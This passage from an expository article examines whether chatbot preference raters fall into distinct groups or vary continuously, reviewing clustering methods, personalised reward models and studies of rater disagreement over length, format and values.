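The artificial labels are important because a model that sorts raters into groups can predict well even when the raters don't form distinct groups. In the population with evenly spread leans, a pooled model has an average loss of 0.693 per label (the negative log-probability, so lower is better). Knowing every rater's exact lean reduces the loss to 0.500. Splitting the raters into two equal groups reduces it from 0.693 to 0.562, which is 68% of the possible reduction. Four groups achieve 90% and eight achieve 97%.

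### Choosing the number of groups

Common methods for choosing the number of groups can't show that there is only one. The silhouette score, for instance, is defined only for two or more clusters. It can also be high when the split is arbitrary. If raters are spread evenly along a line, dividing them at the midpoint gives an average silhouette of about 0.63.

*Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) used k-means to group people who had judged whether texts were sexist. For the 348 English raters, the silhouette score was highest with three clusters, at 0.43. Their members answered "yes" to 22%, 44% and 64% of texts on average. These rates are evenly spaced, so the clusters look more like slices of a continuum than distinct kinds of rater. For the Spanish raters, the score was highest with two clusters, but the paper kept three, partly because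 raters' "yes" rates were then closer to their cluster's average. Adding clusters usually has that effect, whether or not distinct groups exist.

Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, set the number of clusters to the smallest number of labels on any item and preferred odd numbers to avoid tied votes. This choice is convenient for training, but it isn't based on how many distinct groups the raters form.

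A more defensible procedure starts with one group and adds another only if held-out predictions improve by more than the uncertainty in that improvement, which the analyst can estimate by resampling raters. Each new group should also prefer the opposite response from the other groups on some pairs, and should reappear in most of the resamples. If predictions keep improving a little with every added group, a continuous model probably describes the raters better.

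### What raters disagree about

Zhang and colleagues, who released the individual labels for MultiPref and HelpSteer2, also studied why raters disagreed. They counted a response pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one rater who significantly preferred it.

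The researchers developed ten categories for the causes of divergence from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. Three of the researchers then coded 50 more pairs from each dataset, and a pair could fall into several categories.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
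| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Refusing on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |

With so few examples, these percentages could easily be off by ten points. Still, length and format clearly matter more than errors, which is evidence against treating every dissenting label as a mistake.

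The paper concludes that most disagreements come from individual tastes. But the researchers inferred the causes by reading the responses, and they analysed response pairs one at a time instead of following each rater across pairs. One rater may choose a short answer about necklaces and a long one about physics, while another does the reverse. Both pairs would count as disagreements about length, though neither rater consistently prefers short or long answers.

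### Lasting differences between individuals

Other studies do follow raters from one item to the next. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) gave language models examples of a rater's past choices and asked them to predict that rater's other choices. As a control, it used examples from other raters. A rater's own examples worked better for 20 of 21 raters on helpfulness and for 15 of 21 on harmlessness. The evidence is strong for helpfulness but modest for harmlessness, since chance alone would produce 15 or more about 4% of the time.

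Even when individual raters differ, dividing them into groups may not help much. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) split 21 raters into two groups and trained a reward model for each. The group models chose the preferred response 53.2% and 52.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the pooled model. All three were barely better than guessing, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the two groups were real. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) notes that some studies have found ordinary models to be as good as personalised ones, or better.

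### Clumps or a spread

The largest relevant survey found a spread of values rather than distinct groups. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 15,000 people in total. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four responses to each. Researchers had prepared three of the responses: one at each end of a value scale, such as secular to traditional, and one balanced between the two. They scored the choices 0, 0.5 or 1 and averaged each person's scores. People varied widely within every country, but the averages formed a single hump centred near "balanced".

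This is good evidence against strongly opposed camps on these values, but weaker evidence against mildly opposed ones, because each person's score rests on few choices. If the two main scales were equally common, a participant saw about seven prompts on each. If members of two opposing camps chose their own end of the scale 60% of the time, the balanced response 30% and the other end 10%, participants' averages over seven prompts would still show two humps. At 45%, 30% and 25%, the humps would merge into one.

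*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) looked for features of responses that divided raters in the Community Alignment dataset. It estimated how strongly each feature affected each rater's choices, then measured how much these effects varied between raters. The most divisive feature was the use of paragraphs instead of bulleted lists. Its effect had a standard deviation of 0.42, compared with 0.22 for the next feature. Most raters preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

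Those 18% could be the tail of a single population rather than a separate group. The model assumes that effects follow a bell curve, and a bell curve of that width has 18% of its area above zero if the average is about −0.38. Because the analysis assumed this shape, it can't rule out two groups. When the researchers had 16 conversations from a rater, fitting individual effects for this one feature improved AUC, a standard accuracy measure, by up to 1.1%.

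Many personalised reward models also assume that raters vary continuously along a few dimensions. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes one such method, LoRe, which learns a handful of basic reward functions and gives each rater a weight on each. A few comparisons are then enough to estimate a new rater's weights. The success of such models shows that people vary in a limited number of ways, which is compatible with either distinct groups or continuous variation. Some of the evidence also comes from artificial raters. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) tested a similar model on PRISM after adding labels generated by language models.

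### Clusters as a useful approximation

The strongest case for discrete groups comes from Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*. They had a language model read some of a rater's labels and write a short description of the rater's values. A second model used the description to predict the rater's other labels. To form clusters, they selected a few descriptions and assigned each rater to the one that best predicted that rater's labels, so raters didn't need to have labeled any of the same items.

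Sorensen and colleagues compared how well a model predicts a rater's labels from clusters and from examples of the rater's own labels. In DICES, where 160 people judged whether chatbot conversations were toxic, two clusters kept 60% of the predictive information in those examples. In OpinionQA, a survey of Americans' opinions, they kept 51%. With eight clusters, predictions in both datasets were about as good as with a separate description for each rater. The researchers suggest that most of these raters may fall into a few patterns of agreement.

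However, a single continuum would produce much the same pattern, since cutting the even spread into two groups gave 68% and cutting it into eight gave 97%. This comparison is rough because the percentages use different baselines. But the two descriptions in DICES differed mainly in how sensitive the rater was to toxicity, and it is easy to imagine sensitivity varying by degree. Clusters kept less of the information in a dataset of hate-speech judgments, though still at least 20%.

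Belay and colleagues found that clusters can be useful even without knowing whether raters form distinct groups. In 40 datasets on sentiment, emotion and hate speech, they grouped raters by agreement rates, which comparison-based clustering would also use. Models trained on the clusters' labels predicted better than models trained on majority votes or on individual raters. *Latent Preference Coding* (2025) likewise found discrete categories slightly more accurate than a continuous variable in its preference model, though it used them mainly because they were simpler and more stable to train.

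*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) objects that group-based reward models usually rely on stable, coherent groups, which real users may not form, and that coarse groups can hide differences among their members. On the even spread, raters who choose the shorter response 51% and 99% of the time get the same model, which predicts 75% for both. The YouGov scores peak in the middle. Gârbacea's schematic drawing, which illustrates the case for personalisation, instead shows users in separate clusters and the pooled model in the empty space between them.

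On current evidence, it is safer to describe chatbot raters as spread along a few dimensions than as split into distinct groups. Clusters are still a reasonable way to summarise that spread when labels are scarce. Small or topic-specific groups remain possible, because no published study appears to have applied all four tests to preference labels.

### Groups and demographics

Developers sometimes use demographic categories as ready-made groups. Sorensen and colleagues found that combining all the available demographic details usually improved predictions only slightly. The exception was OpinionQA, where political affiliation was highly informative. One OpinionQA cluster consisted almost entirely of self-described conservatives, even though the clustering used no information about people's politics. In DICES, by contrast, four clusters cut across every demographic category almost evenly.

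*Whose View of Safety?* (2025) compared how much members of a demographic group agreed with one another about unsafe images with how much they agreed with everyone else, and expressed the result as a ratio. A value of 1 means that members agree no more with one another than with outsiders. Generation Z raters as a whole scored 1.03, but Black Generation Z raters scored 1.38. Combinations of age and gender showed no statistically significant effect. Broad categories can therefore contain more cohesive groups, but a ratio above 1 doesn't rule out many raters whose views fall between a group's and everyone else's.

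### Values or style

In ordinary preference data, raters divide most clearly over style. Length and format were the leading causes of disagreement in HelpSteer2 and among the leading causes in MultiPref, and format was the most divisive feature in Community Alignment. When Sorensen and colleagues clustered PRISM raters, the descriptions contrasted people who like simplicity with people who like nuanced, comprehensive answers, although the sample was small. MultiPref raters also disagreed about refusals, which is closer to a disagreement about values.

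This is partly because raters often see two responses that reflect the same values, so their labels can't reveal a disagreement about values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* sampled four responses at a time from each of 21 language models. On average, 85% of these sets contained no response expressing traditional values, and 70% contained none expressing survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security. Asking one model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" raised the average share of sets with a traditional response from 15% to 60%. An analyst who wants to find groups with different values should create landmark pairs this way.

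Community Alignment used that method, and Movva and colleagues still found that raters disagreed more about format than about anything else. Style may therefore in fact divide raters more than values do on everyday prompts. A developer can accommodate this difference at little risk by letting users choose between lists and paragraphs, whereas tailoring political content could create echo chambers.

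Even a lasting division over content may not reflect different values. Saravanan and colleagues point out that stable differences can also come from style, the standard a rater applies or how the rater understands the task. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another actionable. Ghafouri and colleagues note that such raters can pass every consistency check, and that the remedy may be clearer instructions rather than separate models. Raters' explanations can help distinguish these cases. Community Alignment includes explanations for 44% of its comparisons, so an analyst could read what members of each cluster wrote about the pairs on which the clusters disagree.
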